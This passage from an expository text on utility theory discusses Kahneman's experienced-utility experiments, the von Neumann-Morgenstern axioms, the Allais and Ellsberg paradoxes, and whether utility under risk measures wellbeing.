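The spacing of the ratings also matters. If the boy's numbers show only which moments are worse, we could replace −5 with −20 without changing their order. The quick method would then total −22, and the slow method would have the better total. In the theorem, *v* sets the spacing, but the theorem does not specify which *v* is correct. To find out, someone has to judge how many minutes of mild pain are as bad as one minute of sharp pain. We can add the ratings as they stand only if they are already cardinal, meaning that equal increases count equally wherever they occur on the scale.

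### Preferring the longer pain

The length of an episode has little effect on how people remember it. In a study that Kahneman and colleagues describe, Barbara Fredrickson and Kahneman showed people sixteen short, plotless films. Half were pleasant, such as views of a coral reef, and half were unpleasant, such as an amputation. Each film came in two versions, one about 45 seconds long and the other about two minutes. The viewers used a sliding knob to show how they felt from moment to moment, and later rated each film as a whole.

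The researchers then averaged each viewer's most intense moment and the level near the end, and called the result the Peak-End average. Its correlation with the overall ratings was 0.77 for pleasant films and 0.69 for unpleasant ones. Once they allowed for the Peak-End average, the correlation between a film's length and its rating was close to zero.

Donald Redelmeier and Kahneman found the same pattern among patients at a Toronto hospital having a colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel. The patients reported their discomfort every minute and afterwards rated the total pain. The procedures took 23 minutes on average but varied widely in length. The patients' later ratings had a correlation of 0.67 with the Peak-End average and only 0.03 with the length of the procedure.

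If people remember pain in this way, it should be possible to make them remember a painful episode as less bad by adding milder pain to it. Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues (1993), in *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less*, tested this with cold water. In the short trial, each participant kept one hand in water at 14°C for 60 seconds. In the long trial, the other hand spent 60 seconds at 14°C and then another 30 seconds while the experimenter secretly warmed the water to 15°C, which was still painful but, for most people, less so. Half the participants did the short trial first. The experimenters later asked each participant to choose which trial to repeat.

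In the main experiment, 22 of the 32 people chose the long trial. They had been rating their pain throughout, on a scale from 0 to 14. For 21 of them, it fell by at least two points during the extra half-minute, and 17 of these chose the long trial. Of the eleven whose pain hardly fell, only five did. The average rating in the group of 21 was 8.5 after 60 seconds and 4.4 after 90. If we suppose, to keep the sum simple, that their pain was 8.5 for the whole of the first minute and then fell steadily, we get these figures:

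| | Short trial | Long trial |
|---|---|---|
| Total pain (points × seconds) | 510 | 703.5 |
| Peak-End average | 8.5 | 6.45 |
| People who chose to repeat it | 4 | 17 |

That simplification affects the exact totals but not their order. The long trial contained all the pain of the short trial plus another half-minute of pain, so it was worse on any scale that counts pain as worse than a neutral state. Yet most of these people remembered it as less bad and chose to repeat it. For them, the long trial had lower total utility than the short one but higher remembered utility and decision utility, so no single measure of utility can match all three rankings.

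The experimenters found no other reason for choosing the long trial that would undermine this conclusion. Nobody said they wanted to endure more pain, and everyone took their hand out as soon as they could. Relief was stronger after the short trial, and most people knew which trial had lasted longer. In unpublished experiments, Carol Varey and Kahneman asked people to choose between hypothetical records of a long trial and a short one, and almost everyone chose the short one. The people who went through the real trials seem simply to have chosen the one whose memory they disliked less.

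The people in the experiment wanted less pain and chose more of it by mistake, whereas Friedman's patient knows how bad her last months will be and thinks something else matters more. A preference-satisfaction theorist who counts only informed preferences can therefore agree with a hedonist that the short trial was better for the people in the experiment, but the two would still disagree about the patient.

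Kahneman's collaborators found the same result in other experiments. Another 37 people did the cold-water trials without reporting their pain during them, and 65 percent chose the long one. Charles Schreiber and Kahneman used noise instead of water. Their listeners preferred ten seconds of unpleasant sound at 78 decibels followed by four seconds at 66 decibels over the ten seconds alone, and they kept this preference across ten decisions.

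*Memories of colonoscopy* (Redelmeier and colleagues, 2003) reports the largest test, a randomised trial that followed 682 colonoscopy patients for a median of 5.3 years. For half of the patients, without their knowledge, the doctor left the tip of the instrument in place for about a minute after finishing the examination. The extra minute was uncomfortable, but for many of them it hurt less than what had come before. Patients then ranked the procedure among seven other unpleasant experiences, from one (least unpleasant) to eight (worst). The average rank was 4.1 for the longer procedure and 4.6 for the ordinary one.

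About half the patients later returned for another colonoscopy, and the odds of returning were 1.41 times as high after the longer procedure. If the two groups were equal in size, that means roughly 54% returned after the longer procedure and 46% after the shorter one. The evidence for an effect on memory is fairly strong (*P* = 0.002), but the evidence for an effect on return rates is weaker (*P* = 0.038).

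These episodes were all short, and the people in them only watched, listened or waited. No episode mixed pleasure with pain. Kahneman and colleagues admit that the pattern may be specific to such cases, so we shouldn't assume that people remember a marriage or a career by its worst and last moments.

### Choosing against expected happiness

The cold-water experiment shows that people can fail to get the most pleasant experience even when they want it. It leaves open whether they usually want it. To find out, researchers have to compare people's choices with how those people expect each option to feel, because a bad forecast can't explain why someone chooses an option they expect to enjoy less.

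Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues (2012), in *What Do You Think Would Make You Happier?*, put hypothetical choices to 2,699 people: patients in a Denver doctor's waiting room, a representative sample of American adults, and students at Cornell University. One choice was between a job that paid $80,000 a year and left time for about seven and a half hours of sleep a night, and a job that paid $140,000 but allowed only six. People answered one or both of two questions: which job they thought they would choose, and which they thought would make them happier or more satisfied with their lives.

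Among respondents who answered both questions, the option they would choose matched the one they expected to make them happier 83 percent of the time on average, but the disagreements were systematic. In Denver, 12 percent expected to be happier with more sleep but chose the money, and only 1 percent did the reverse. Among the Cornell students, the figures were 23 percent and 1 percent. The same tendency appeared in all seven scenarios that offered more money in exchange for something else. Among students who expected either a practical career or following their interests to make them happier, 35 percent chose the career even though they expected to be happier following their interests.

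For comparison, the researchers included a choice between an apple and an orange, where they expected only enjoyment to matter. Only 5 percent of the students who expected to enjoy one more than the other gave conflicting answers. This suggests that people understood the questions and that carelessness alone did not cause the larger gaps elsewhere.

The students also said how each option would affect eleven other parts of their lives. Expected happiness alone explained 38 percent of the variation in their choices within each scenario. The other eleven together explained 21 percent, and adding them to happiness raised the figure only to 41 percent. Happiness was therefore by far the best single predictor, but a sense of purpose, control over one's life, the family's happiness and social status also helped to predict choices, even when a student expected the options to make her equally happy.

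These choices had no real consequences for the people making them, and some people may have answered the two questions differently only because they saw them together. When each person answered only one question, the average gap between choice and expected happiness shrank from 10.8 percentage points to 7.4.

In *Can Marginal Rates of Substitution Be Inferred from Happiness Data?* (2014), Benjamin and the same three colleagues studied a choice with real consequences. Graduating medical students in the United States rank the residencies, or hospital training programmes, where they have interviewed. A national matching system uses these rankings to place them and gives them almost no reason to misreport what they want. The economists surveyed 561 students from 23 medical schools soon after the deadline for submitting rankings. The students rated each of their top four programmes on how happy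 and how satisfied with life they expected to be there, and on a ladder from the worst possible life for them to the best. They also rated nine features of each programme.

The economists could then estimate how much weight each feature had in the students' choices and in each kind of expected wellbeing. The figures below, calculated from their estimates, show the weights of three features relative to social life, which has a weight of 1 in every row.

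| What students were ranking | Prestige and status | Career prospects | Appeal to the student's partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| The programmes they wanted | 1.6 | 2.0 | 1.6 |
| Happiness during the residency | 0.0 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Happiness over four periods of life | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Satisfaction with life during the residency | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Place on the ladder | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.3 |

A student choosing a programme would give up two points of social life for one point of career prospects, but only about a third of a point if her sole aim were to be happy during the residency. The happiness that a good career brings later explains little of this difference. The gap hardly narrows in the third row, which also includes the happiness that students expected in their first ten years of practice, the rest of their careers and retirement.

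The ladder comes closest to measuring what is better for the student herself. When any two programmes were compared, the one she had ranked higher also scored higher on the ladder in 65 percent of cases, scored lower in 17 percent and tied in the rest. But prestige and the partner's wishes had much more weight in students' choices than in their ladder scores. The obvious explanation for the difference in the case of the partner's wishes is that students cared about their partners as well as themselves.

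Only about 18 percent of the students contacted took part, so they may not be typical. They also answered after making their choices, which may have led them to predict more happiness at the programmes they had already put first. If so, the true gap between choice and expected happiness is larger than the one in the table. Either way, the students were comparing the same programmes with the same information. UCLA Anderson Review's *The Unhappy Quest for a Happiness Index* suggests that some choices that look like failures to pursue happiness may not be mistakes.

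### Disputes over experienced utility

The oldest objection to experienced utility is that nobody can measure private feelings. Kahneman and colleagues reply that loudness is just as private, and psychologists have measured it for decades. They also report a study in which an observer estimated the discomfort of 53 colonoscopy patients every minute. The Peak-End average of those estimates had a correlation of 0.71 with the patients' own later ratings. Such results support the claim that reports of pain track something real, but give less support to the claim that one scale can cover every pleasant or unpleasant feeling. A patient may be frightened or bored as well as in pain, and a rating of her pain leaves those feelings out.

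It is harder to decide where an episode ends. Memories, hopes and fears are experiences too, so Kahneman and colleagues count a safari in Kenya together with the slide shows and storytelling that follow it. The same rule applies to the cold-water trials. In the calculation above, the extra half-minute added 193.5 point-seconds of pain. Someone who found the long trial one point less unpleasant to remember than the short one would make this up after a little over three minutes of remembering. Few people are likely to think about a cold hand for that long, so the short trial was probably still better overall. We can be much less sure about the colonoscopy, because a patient who remembers less pain may be more willing to return, and the next examination might find a cancer early enough to treat. Nobody has measured a patient's whole life, but we might have to do so to be certain of leaving nothing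 out.

Some people would object to the sum even if we could calculate it for a whole life. Two lives could contain exactly the same moments in a different order, so that one gets steadily better and the other steadily worse. Their total utility would be the same, because the order of the moments makes no difference. Kahneman and colleagues can reply that an improving life usually contains more hope, which its moments already include, but in this example the moments are the same. Anyone who still thinks the improving life is better for the person living it must reject their third condition, which lets us judge each part of an episode without looking at the rest.

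Other goods don't consist in experience at all. Friedman describes a version of the philosopher Robert Nozick's experience machine that would give him a convincing illusion of a life slightly better than his own, with a little more money and better-behaved children. He would refuse to enter it, because he wants his children to exist and wants people actually to read his books. His refusal shows that he prefers something other than the best experiences, but it does not by itself show that staying out would be better for him. A hedonist can say that he is sacrificing some of his own good for things he values more. To reject hedonism we also have to make a judgement about wellbeing and believe, as many people do, that the illusory life would be worse for Friedman himself.

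Kahneman and colleagues limited their analysis to cases where a "separate value judgment" makes experienced utility relevant. They wrote that some such cases certainly exist, but did not claim that pleasure is all that matters. The cold-water trials, unlike the choice of a residency, are a good candidate because the two trials hardly differed except in how much they hurt.

In *Experienced utility as a standard of policy evaluation*, Kahneman and Sugden (2005) considered whether governments could use measurements of experience to assess the benefits of a policy. The usual alternative is to ask people what they prefer, but their answers depend on forecasts that are often wrong. People underestimate how well they will adapt to new circumstances and exaggerate the importance of whatever they happen to be thinking about. These errors are a good reason to distrust a healthy person's guess about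 life with a disability, but a weaker reason to set aside the medical students' choices, because those choices differed from the students' own forecasts of happiness, accurate or not.

It also doesn't follow that officials should overrule people who choose the less pleasant option. Kahneman and colleagues said they were rejecting only one argument against paternalism, that people should be left alone because they generally know what is good for them. They thought the value of freedom and the risk that officials would abuse their power were better reasons to leave people alone.

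## Utility constructed from choices under risk

Von Neumann and Morgenstern set the distances between outcomes on a utility scale by asking how large a chance of something better would make up for the risk of something worse, rather than by asking about minutes of pain. A person can answer without reporting how anything feels.

Choices under risk depend on the spacing between utility numbers as well as their order. If a woman prefers coffee to tea and tea to water, scores of 3, 2 and 1 fit her ranking, and so do scores of 100, 2 and 1. An even chance of coffee or water averages 2 on the first set of scores, the same as tea, but 50.5 on the second. Advice to maximise the average therefore gives her no guidance unless something narrows the choice of numbers.

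### Measuring tea with a gamble

Water, the worst of the three drinks, gets a utility of 0, and coffee, the best, gets a utility of 1. These two numbers are as arbitrary as 0 and 100 on the Celsius scale. The woman then chooses between tea for certain and a gamble that gives her coffee with probability *p* and water otherwise. She takes the gamble when *p* is 0.95 and the tea when *p* is 0.2. If she is indifferent when *p* is 0.7, tea gets a utility of 0.7.

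We can now predict how she ranks prospects that nobody has asked her about. Take a raffle that gives coffee with probability 0.3, tea with probability 0.5 and water with probability 0.2. Its expected utility, the probability-weighted average of the utilities, is

(0.3 × 1) + (0.5 × 0.7) + (0.2 × 0) = 0.65

She should therefore like the raffle slightly less than tea for certain, and exactly as much as a 65 percent chance of coffee.

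The average works because she is indifferent between tea and the 70 percent gamble, so we can replace the tea with the gamble. Her chance of coffee is then 0.3 from the original coffee tickets plus 0.5 × 0.7 from the replaced tea tickets, for a total of 0.65. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, stress that the average comes only from replacing prospects with equivalent ones and then simplifying the probabilities.

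The same method extends to drinks outside the original range. If she is indifferent between coffee and an 80 percent chance of hot chocolate (with water otherwise), hot chocolate has a utility of 1/0.8, or 1.25. If she is indifferent between water and a gamble with a 20 percent chance of coffee and an 80 percent chance of sour milk, sour milk has a utility of −0.25, because (0.2 × 1) + (0.8 × −0.25) = 0.

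### The four axioms

The method works exactly when a person's preferences among prospects satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms. In the table, A ≽ B means she ranks A at least as high as B, A ≻ B means she prefers A to B, and *p*A + (1 − *p*)C is a gamble that gives A with probability *p* and C otherwise.

| Axiom | In words | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | She can rank any two prospects, if only as equals | A ≽ B or B ≽ A |
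| Transitivity | Her rankings never run in a circle | If A ≽ B and B ≽ C, then A ≽ C |
| Continuity | If B lies between A and C, some gamble on A and C is better than B and another is worse | If A ≻ B ≻ C, then *p*A + (1 − *p*)C ≻ B ≻ *q*A + (1 − *q*)C for some *p* and *q* strictly between 0 and 1 |
| Independence | Mixing two prospects with the same third prospect, in the same proportion, leaves their order unchanged | For any C and any *p* above 0 and up to 1, A ≽ B exactly when *p*A + (1 − *p*)C ≽ *p*B + (1 − *p*)C |

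Completeness guarantees that the woman can compare tea with every gamble we offer her. Without it, she might be unable to compare tea with any gamble whose probability of winning is between 50 and 80 percent, and we couldn't assign tea a single utility.

Independence ensures that she always prefers a higher chance of coffee. If each gamble is a draw from 100 raffle tickets, a 70 percent gamble and a 60 percent gamble both give coffee on sixty tickets and water on thirty. They differ only in the last ten, which give coffee in the 70 percent gamble and water in the other. She prefers coffee to water, so by independence she prefers the 70 percent gamble. By transitivity, if she prefers a gamble to tea, she also prefers every gamble with a higher chance of coffee to tea. So as the chance of coffee rises, she switches from tea to the gamble at a single point.

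Continuity implies that she is indifferent at that point. Suppose the switch comes at 0.7 but she still prefers tea to the 70 percent gamble. By continuity, we could raise the chance of coffee slightly and she would still prefer tea. But this contradicts her preference for the gamble whenever the chance of coffee is above 70 percent. A similar argument shows that she cannot prefer the 70 percent gamble to tea.

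Someone who prefers coffee to tea but would accept no risk of death, however small, to get coffee instead violates continuity. People do take such risks, for example when they cross a busy road to reach a better café, even though the axiom sounds reckless when described this way.

Independence also justified replacing tea with the 70 percent gamble inside the raffle. That step needs one more assumption, that she cares only about her overall chance of each drink, not about how many draws decide which one she gets. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* lists this assumption as a fifth axiom, called reduction, while other versions include it in the definition of a prospect.

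The woman's other choices can test the method, although it may look circular because it uses the rule of expected utility to find the utilities that the rule needs. Once tea has a utility of 0.7, an even chance of coffee or tea has an expected utility of 0.85, so she should rank it equal to an 85 percent chance of coffee. If she does not, her preferences violate one of the axioms and no set of vNM utilities fits them.

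### How much freedom the numbers have

Starting from a different pair of drinks would have given different numbers. Suppose that *v* is any other function whose average represents the same preferences among prospects. The woman is indifferent between tea and the 70 percent gamble, so *v* must give them the same value:

*v*(tea) = 0.7 *v*(coffee) + 0.3 *v*(water)

Every drink *x* between water and coffee is likewise equivalent to a gamble that gives coffee with probability *u*(*x*), so

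*v*(*x*) = *u*(*x*) *v*(coffee) + [1 − *u*(*x*)] *v*(water)

Collecting the terms gives

*v*(*x*) = [*v*(coffee) − *v*(water)] *u*(*x*) + *v*(water)

The bracket is a positive constant, because she prefers coffee to water, and the last term is also a constant. So *v* is *au* + *b*, a positive affine transformation of *u*. For a drink outside the range, we repeat the argument with a wider pair of endpoints. Conversely, every positive affine transformation of *u* also represents her preferences, because multiplying all the utilities by a positive *a* and adding *b* does the same to every average, which keeps the prospects in the same order.

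Take 10*u* + 5 as an example, and compare it with squaring, which also keeps the three drinks in order:

| Scale | Water | Tea | Coffee | Average for the 70 percent gamble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *u* | 0 | 0.7 | 1 | 0.7 |
| 10*u* + 5 | 5 | 12 | 15 | 12 |
| *u*² | 0 | 0.49 | 1 | 0.7 |

On the first two scales, the gamble's average equals tea's score, which is correct because she is indifferent between them. On the squared scale, tea scores 0.49 and the gamble averages 0.7, which wrongly predicts that she prefers the gamble. As the economist Kenneth Arrow observed, the squared scale still gives the right predictions if we take square roots before averaging.

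### What "cardinal" means for these numbers

vNM utility is cardinal because only its unit and zero are arbitrary. On every permitted scale, the step from water to tea is 7/3 times the step from tea to coffee (0.7 against 0.3, or 7 against 3). This ratio describes how she trades one chance against another. If her drink were decided by drawing one of 100 tickets, she would be equally pleased to have three tickets upgraded from water to tea or seven upgraded from tea to coffee.

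None of the axioms is about pleasure, intensity of desire or wellbeing. Two women could both be indifferent at 70 percent, one because she enjoys tea nearly as much as coffee and the other because she enjoys tea only moderately but hates to gamble. Their vNM utilities for the three drinks would be the same. Von Neumann and Morgenstern wrote that they had "practically defined numerical utility" as whatever one may legitimately average. In *Rational Behavior, Uncertain Prospects, and Measurable Utility*, Marschak (1950) similarly explained "measurable", which he put in quotation marks, as meaning that a rational man maximises the quantity's expected value.

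Daniel Ellsberg distinguished the two ideas of measurement in *Classic and Current Notions of "Measurable Utility"* (1954). Moscati and Zappia (2024), in *Between Worlds*, credit him with being the first to clarify the peculiar sense in which von Neumann and Morgenstern used the utility function. Ellsberg argued that they and the older economists obtained their numbers by different operations. Economists in the tradition of Jevons relied on introspection, supposing that a person can compare the satisfaction she gains from different changes. Von Neumann and Morgenstern relied on her preferences among gambles. Both methods should put the drinks in the same order, but a woman who feels that tea is halfway between water and coffee may be indifferent between tea and a gamble on the other two when her chance of getting the better one is 70 percent rather than 50. Her two sets of numbers would then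 be different cardinal quantities, like the side lengths and volumes of cubes.

William Baumol, who had once read the book as an attempt to revive the older utility, published *The Cardinal Utility Which Is Ordinal* in 1958. He promised to show that the new index was "just an ordinal measure" in the older economists' sense (quoted in Econlib 2015). For those economists, a cardinal utility measured the intensity of satisfaction, but Baumol pointed out that the new numbers serve only to predict how a person ranks lottery tickets. On his analysis, the extra utility of a little more of a good is a rate of exchange, namely the extra chance of winning a standard prize that the person would accept instead.

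The word "ordinal" in Baumol's title can mislead, because neither he nor Ellsberg denied the uniqueness result. The Econlib post began when David Friedman told its author that von Neumann had shown how to make utility cardinal most of a century earlier. The author doubted it, and a colleague sent him to Baumol's article as evidence. Friedman replied that temperature also has an arbitrary unit and zero, and asked whether that made it merely ordinal. Friedman and Baumol can both be right, since Friedman's claim holds if "cardinal" describes which changes of scale preserve the information in the numbers, and Baumol's holds if it describes a measure of satisfaction.

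In 1954, the statistician Leonard Savage similarly warned readers not to confuse vNM utility with "the now almost obsolete notion of utility in riskless situations" (quoted in Quiggin (2002), *Expected utility*). Quiggin adds that von Neumann and Morgenstern themselves denied that the cardinal character of their function had any normative significance. Whether the function corresponds to something in the mind is still in dispute, according to Moscati (2023), in *The History and Methodology of Expected Utility*.

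The warning matters for the claim that rational people maximise expected utility. If "utility" means vNM utility, the claim follows from the axioms, provided that rational people satisfy them. If it means strength of desire, the argument needs the further premise that a person's vNM utilities measure how strongly she desires things. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* lists this premise separately as the claim that the function constructed from her preferences is her "true utility function". Bernoulli's hypothesis is the corresponding premise about wellbeing.

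### Allais's choices

Independence is the most contested of the four axioms. In 1953 the French economist Maurice Allais published a pair of choices in which many people violate it. We can describe them as raffles with 100 tickets and prizes in millions of francs:

| Option | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2 to 11 | Tickets 12 to 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| B | 0 | 500 | 100 |
| C | 100 | 100 | 0 |
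| D | 0 | 500 | 0 |

Many people choose A over B because A makes them rich for certain. Many of the same people choose D over C because D has a much bigger prize and its 10 percent chance of winning is only slightly lower than C's 11 percent.

No utility function fits both choices. If we give winning nothing a utility of 0, choosing A over B means that

*u*(100) > 0.10 *u*(500) + 0.89 *u*(100)

and therefore that 0.11 *u*(100) > 0.10 *u*(500). Choosing D over C means that 0.10 *u*(500) > 0.11 *u*(100), which is the opposite. The table shows where independence comes in. A and B give the same prize on tickets 12 to 100, and so do C and D. On the other eleven tickets, A is identical to C and B is identical to D. Anyone who prefers A to B should therefore prefer C to D.

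The usual reply is that the axioms describe how a rational person would choose, and that people who choose A and D have made a mistake. Savage had made those choices himself when he first saw the problem. He then set out the prizes ticket by ticket, as in the table, and decided he preferred C to D. He thought tickets 12 to 100 should not affect his choice, because they pay the same whichever option he takes.

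This argument persuades people who care only about what each ticket pays. Someone may also care about being certain to win, which is a feature of A as a whole and not of any one ticket. Another defence of independence is to redescribe the outcomes. A person who draws ticket 1 after choosing B has given up a certain fortune, and may feel much worse than someone who draws it after choosing D. If so, the two zeros in the table are different outcomes and her choices do not violate independence. But as with the dinner guest and the last apple, this defence is informative only if she really would feel that regret, and not if we add it just to save the axiom.

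The philosopher Lara Buchak, in *Risk and Rationality* (2013), instead gives up independence and defends the choices as rational. In her theory, risk-weighted expected utility, a person has a utility function and a function *r* that sets how much weight she gives to a chance of doing better. To value a gamble, she starts with the utility of its worst outcome and adds each possible improvement in utility, weighted by *r* of the probability of doing at least that well. If *r*(*p*) = *p*, this is ordinary expected utility. A cautious person might have *r*(*p*) = *p*², so that a 50 percent chance of an improvement gets a weight of 0.25.

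Suppose that a person with this *r* gives the three prizes utilities of 0, 1 and 1.5. For her, A is worth 1 and B is worth

(0.99² × 1) + (0.10² × 0.5) = 0.985

C is worth 0.11² × 1 = 0.0121, and D is worth 0.10² × 1.5 = 0.015. She chooses A and D, as many people do. With the same utilities, someone who maximised ordinary expected utility would choose B and D.

The utility we infer from a gamble depends on the theory of choice we assume. In the tea experiment, the woman's indifference shows that tea has a utility of 0.7 only if she satisfies independence. If she instead follows Buchak's theory with *r*(*p*) = *p*², a 70 percent chance of coffee is worth 0.49 to her, so tea has a utility of 0.49. Her answer fits both theories, but we can tell them apart by asking what chance of coffee she values as much as an even chance of coffee or tea. Ordinary expected utility predicts 85 percent. Buchak's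 theory gives the even chance a value of 0.49 + (0.25 × 0.51) = 0.6175, so it predicts about 79 percent.

### Deriving probabilities as well

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's gambles come with stated probabilities, like those of a raffle, but most real choices don't. A woman deciding whether to carry an umbrella has to rely on her own degree of belief that it will rain, and we cannot use her choice to find her utilities until we know that degree of belief. The Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey had already shown in 1926 how to find both a person's degrees of belief and their utilities from their preferences.

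*Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* explains that his method begins with a proposition she doesn't care about, such as that the number of stars is even. If she is indifferent between "coffee if it is even, water if it is odd" and "water if it is even, coffee if it is odd", she must consider the two possibilities equally likely. This gives us an even chance without a coin, which we can use to build a scale. A drink she ranks equal to an even chance of coffee or water gets 0.5, a drink she ranks equal to an even chance of that drink or coffee gets 0.75, and so on. We keep halving the gaps until we have placed tea as exactly as we like.

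With utilities in hand, we can find how likely she thinks rain is. Suppose she is indifferent between orange juice, with a utility of 0.76, and a bet that gives her coffee if it rains and tea if it does not. The juice and the bet must have the same expected utility, so her probability for rain is

(0.76 − 0.7) / (1 − 0.7) = 0.2

The calculation assumes that the weather doesn't affect how much she likes each drink. If she likes coffee more on wet days, she will value the bet more for that reason, and we will overestimate how likely she thinks rain is.

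Ramsey's method also requires preferences about some odd bets. One example in the textbook is a bet that brings peace in Syria if the number of stars is even and the ability to play the piano if it is odd. Anyone who believed she had been offered this bet would conclude that one of the two would happen, which would change the beliefs we set out to measure. So the method works at best with her current ranking of such bets, not with what she would choose if offered them. Ramsey's axioms also require that, for any two outcomes, there is another whose value to her is midway between them, which rationality does not seem to require.

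In *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), Savage derived probabilities first and then utilities. If a person would rather win a prize when it rains than win the same prize when a coin lands heads, she thinks rain is more likely than heads. By comparing rain with events defined by longer and longer series of coin tosses, we can narrow her probability to a single number. Savage proved that anyone whose preferences satisfy his seven postulates acts as if she had one set of probabilities and maximised expected utility. His second postulate, the sure-thing principle, plays the same role as the independence axiom. In an example from Moscati and Zappia, two courses of action both pay $100 if a certain event happens. Someone who prefers one of them should still prefer it if both instead pay nothing when that event happens.

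Ellsberg challenged that postulate in 1961 with an urn of 90 balls. Thirty are red, and the other sixty are black or yellow in unknown proportions. Most people he asked would rather bet $100 on red than on black, but would rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". No probabilities fit both preferences. The first implies that red is more likely than black, and the second implies the reverse, since yellow wins in both of the second pair of bets. Ellsberg put the problem to several leading decision theorists. Samuelson's choices obeyed the postulates. Howard Raiffa's violated them at first, but he felt guilty and corrected his choices. Savage had changed his mind about Allais's raffles, but this time he violated his own postulate and kept to his choice.

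## Whether utility under risk measures how good outcomes are

A person whose preferences satisfy the axioms has vNM utilities, but these may not measure how good the outcomes are for her. The claim that they do is Bernoulli's hypothesis, which Broome named after the author of the 1738 paper. It holds that the best prospect for a person is the one with the highest expected wellbeing. If *w* is her wellbeing in an outcome and *u* is the outcome's vNM utility, then

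*u* = *aw* + *b*

where *a* is positive. One gain in wellbeing is therefore twice as large as another exactly when the gain in utility is twice as large.

Anyone who infers wellbeing from choices must assume that people prefer whatever is better for them, but a father who gets up early only for his daughter's sake does not. Greaves avoids this problem by applying the axioms to a ranking of prospects by how good they are for the person, whatever she prefers. Utility and wellbeing then rank outcomes in the same order by definition, but it remains open whether differences in utility are proportional to differences in wellbeing. We can isolate that question by considering people who care only about their own good.

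Economists often answer this question without noticing. A utility function for money is concave if each extra dollar adds less utility than the one before. Someone who prefers $50 to an even chance of $0 or $100 has a concave vNM function. In *Risk Aversion and Expected-Utility Theory* (2000), Matthew Rabin writes that expected utility theory can explain such caution only if a person has "lower marginal utility for additional wealth when she is wealthy". If "utility" means vNM utility, this restates that the function is concave. A reader who takes it to mean that extra money does a person less good when she is rich has assumed Bernoulli's hypothesis.

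### One choice with several explanations

Suppose that a woman with no other money is indifferent between $25 for certain and an even chance of $0 or $100. Suppose also that all her choices between gambles fit a vNM utility equal to the square root of the money. The $25 has a utility of 5, and the gamble averages (0 + 10)/2 = 5. At least three explanations fit:

| How good money is for her | Good from the first $25 | Good from the next $75 | Her attitude to risks to her good |
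|---|---|---|---|
| The square root of the amount | 5 | 5 | Neutral |
| The amount to the power ¾ | 11.2 | 20.4 | Some dislike |
| The amount itself | 25 | 75 | Stronger dislike |

If good is the square root of money, she ranks prospects by their average good. If good is proportional to money, she ranks them by the average square root of her good, so she would give up some good on average to avoid risk. Both methods, like the one in the middle row, average the square root of money, so all three predict the same choice from any set of gambles. Observing more of her choices would therefore not tell us which is correct.

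The explanations differ on how much good money does her. Suppose a charity could give her $25 when she has nothing, or $75 when she already has $25. The two gifts do equal good if good is the square root of money, but the $75 does three times as much good if good is proportional to money. Greaves calls it a platitude that a hundred dollars improves a person's life more when she is very poor than when she is comfortable. The platitude counts against the proportional explanation but fits the other two.

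Broome thinks that risks to good may well be bad. He imagines that the goodness of a day depends only on how many hours a person spends thinking about deep problems in philosophy. Bernoulli's hypothesis then implies that one hour for certain is no better than an even chance of two hours or none. Bernoulli had shown that $100 for certain can be better than an even chance of $200 or nothing. According to Broome, nobody noticed for two centuries that expected utility theory allows the same attitude towards risks to wellbeing. He thinks this is why the theory lost favour among economists in the early twentieth century.

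In 1951 Kenneth Arrow denied that von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem gives their scale "any special ethical significance", because we could square every utility and still describe the same choices by taking square roots before averaging. The woman's utilities for $0, $25 and $100 are 0, 5 and 10, so her squared utilities equal the dollar amounts. The original scale is more convenient because we can average it directly, but that convenience is not evidence about wellbeing.

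Arrow also warned that using the scale to judge policies would let people's tastes for gambling determine the distribution of income. Suppose the woman took up poker and came to regard the even chance as worth $50, so that her utility became proportional to money. Anyone who infers her wellbeing from her choices must now say that the next $75 does her three times as much good as the first $25, although she would still spend the money on the same things. A defender of Bernoulli's hypothesis can save it by replying that poker changed her preferences but not which gambles are good for her. On that view, however, her choices no longer reveal her wellbeing.

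### Weighing a possible gain against a possible loss

Broome finds the hypothesis implausible at first sight, but he constructs a simple argument for it. As the first premise, he suggests that calling one amount of wellbeing greater than another means that it counts for more when we weigh the two against each other to decide what is better overall.

The second premise is that we weigh amounts of wellbeing when we evaluate gambles. Suppose that outcome *x* is better for a person than *y*, that *y* is better for her than *z*, and that *y* for certain is better for her than an even chance of *x* or *z*. If she takes the gamble instead of *y*, she is as likely to gain by getting *x* as to lose by getting *z*. The gamble is worse overall, so the loss counts for more. By the first premise, the loss is a larger amount of wellbeing than the gain.

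The vNM utilities agree. Since *y* is better than the gamble,

*u*(*y*) > ½*u*(*x*) + ½*u*(*z*)

and rearranging gives

*u*(*y*) − *u*(*z*) > *u*(*x*) − *u*(*y*)

For the woman with no money, $25 is exactly as good as the gamble, so going from $0 to $25 must improve her wellbeing as much as going from $25 to $100. Repeating this reasoning for many gambles leads to the conclusion that utility measures wellbeing cardinally.

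Broome calls this argument weak because it ignores the possibility that risk to wellbeing is itself bad. If it is, the gamble could be worse even if the gain is larger than the loss. He thinks the argument becomes much stronger when combined with Harsanyi's theorem, which also weighs one person's wellbeing against another's.

Some of the harm of risk is part of the outcomes. If the woman lies awake before the coin toss or is bitter when she loses, her wellbeing is lower, and a full description of the outcomes includes this. Broome's objection requires that risk can also make a prospect worse for her without making any outcome worse. The vNM axioms allow this, because someone who ranks prospects by the average square root of her good satisfies all of them. But the objection also requires amounts of good that don't depend on how she ranks gambles. Without them, we could not say that the next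 $75 does her more good than the first $25 and that only the risk puts her off.

### Scales that do not rely on gambles

Greaves knows of only three proposals for measuring differences in wellbeing without relying on vNM utility. The first assumes hedonism and counts hedonic states, treating all equally happy brain states as one. If exactly two hedonic states lie between A and B, then B is three steps above A. This works only if there are finitely many states between any two, which would be false if happiness varied continuously.

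Allais, among others, adopted the related idea of counting the smallest differences a person can notice. According to Weber's law in psychology, the smallest noticeable change in a stimulus is a fixed proportion of it. If the smallest noticeable change in wealth were 10 percent, doubling any fortune would take about seven steps. Going from $10,000 to $20,000 would then do as much good as going from $1 million to $2 million.

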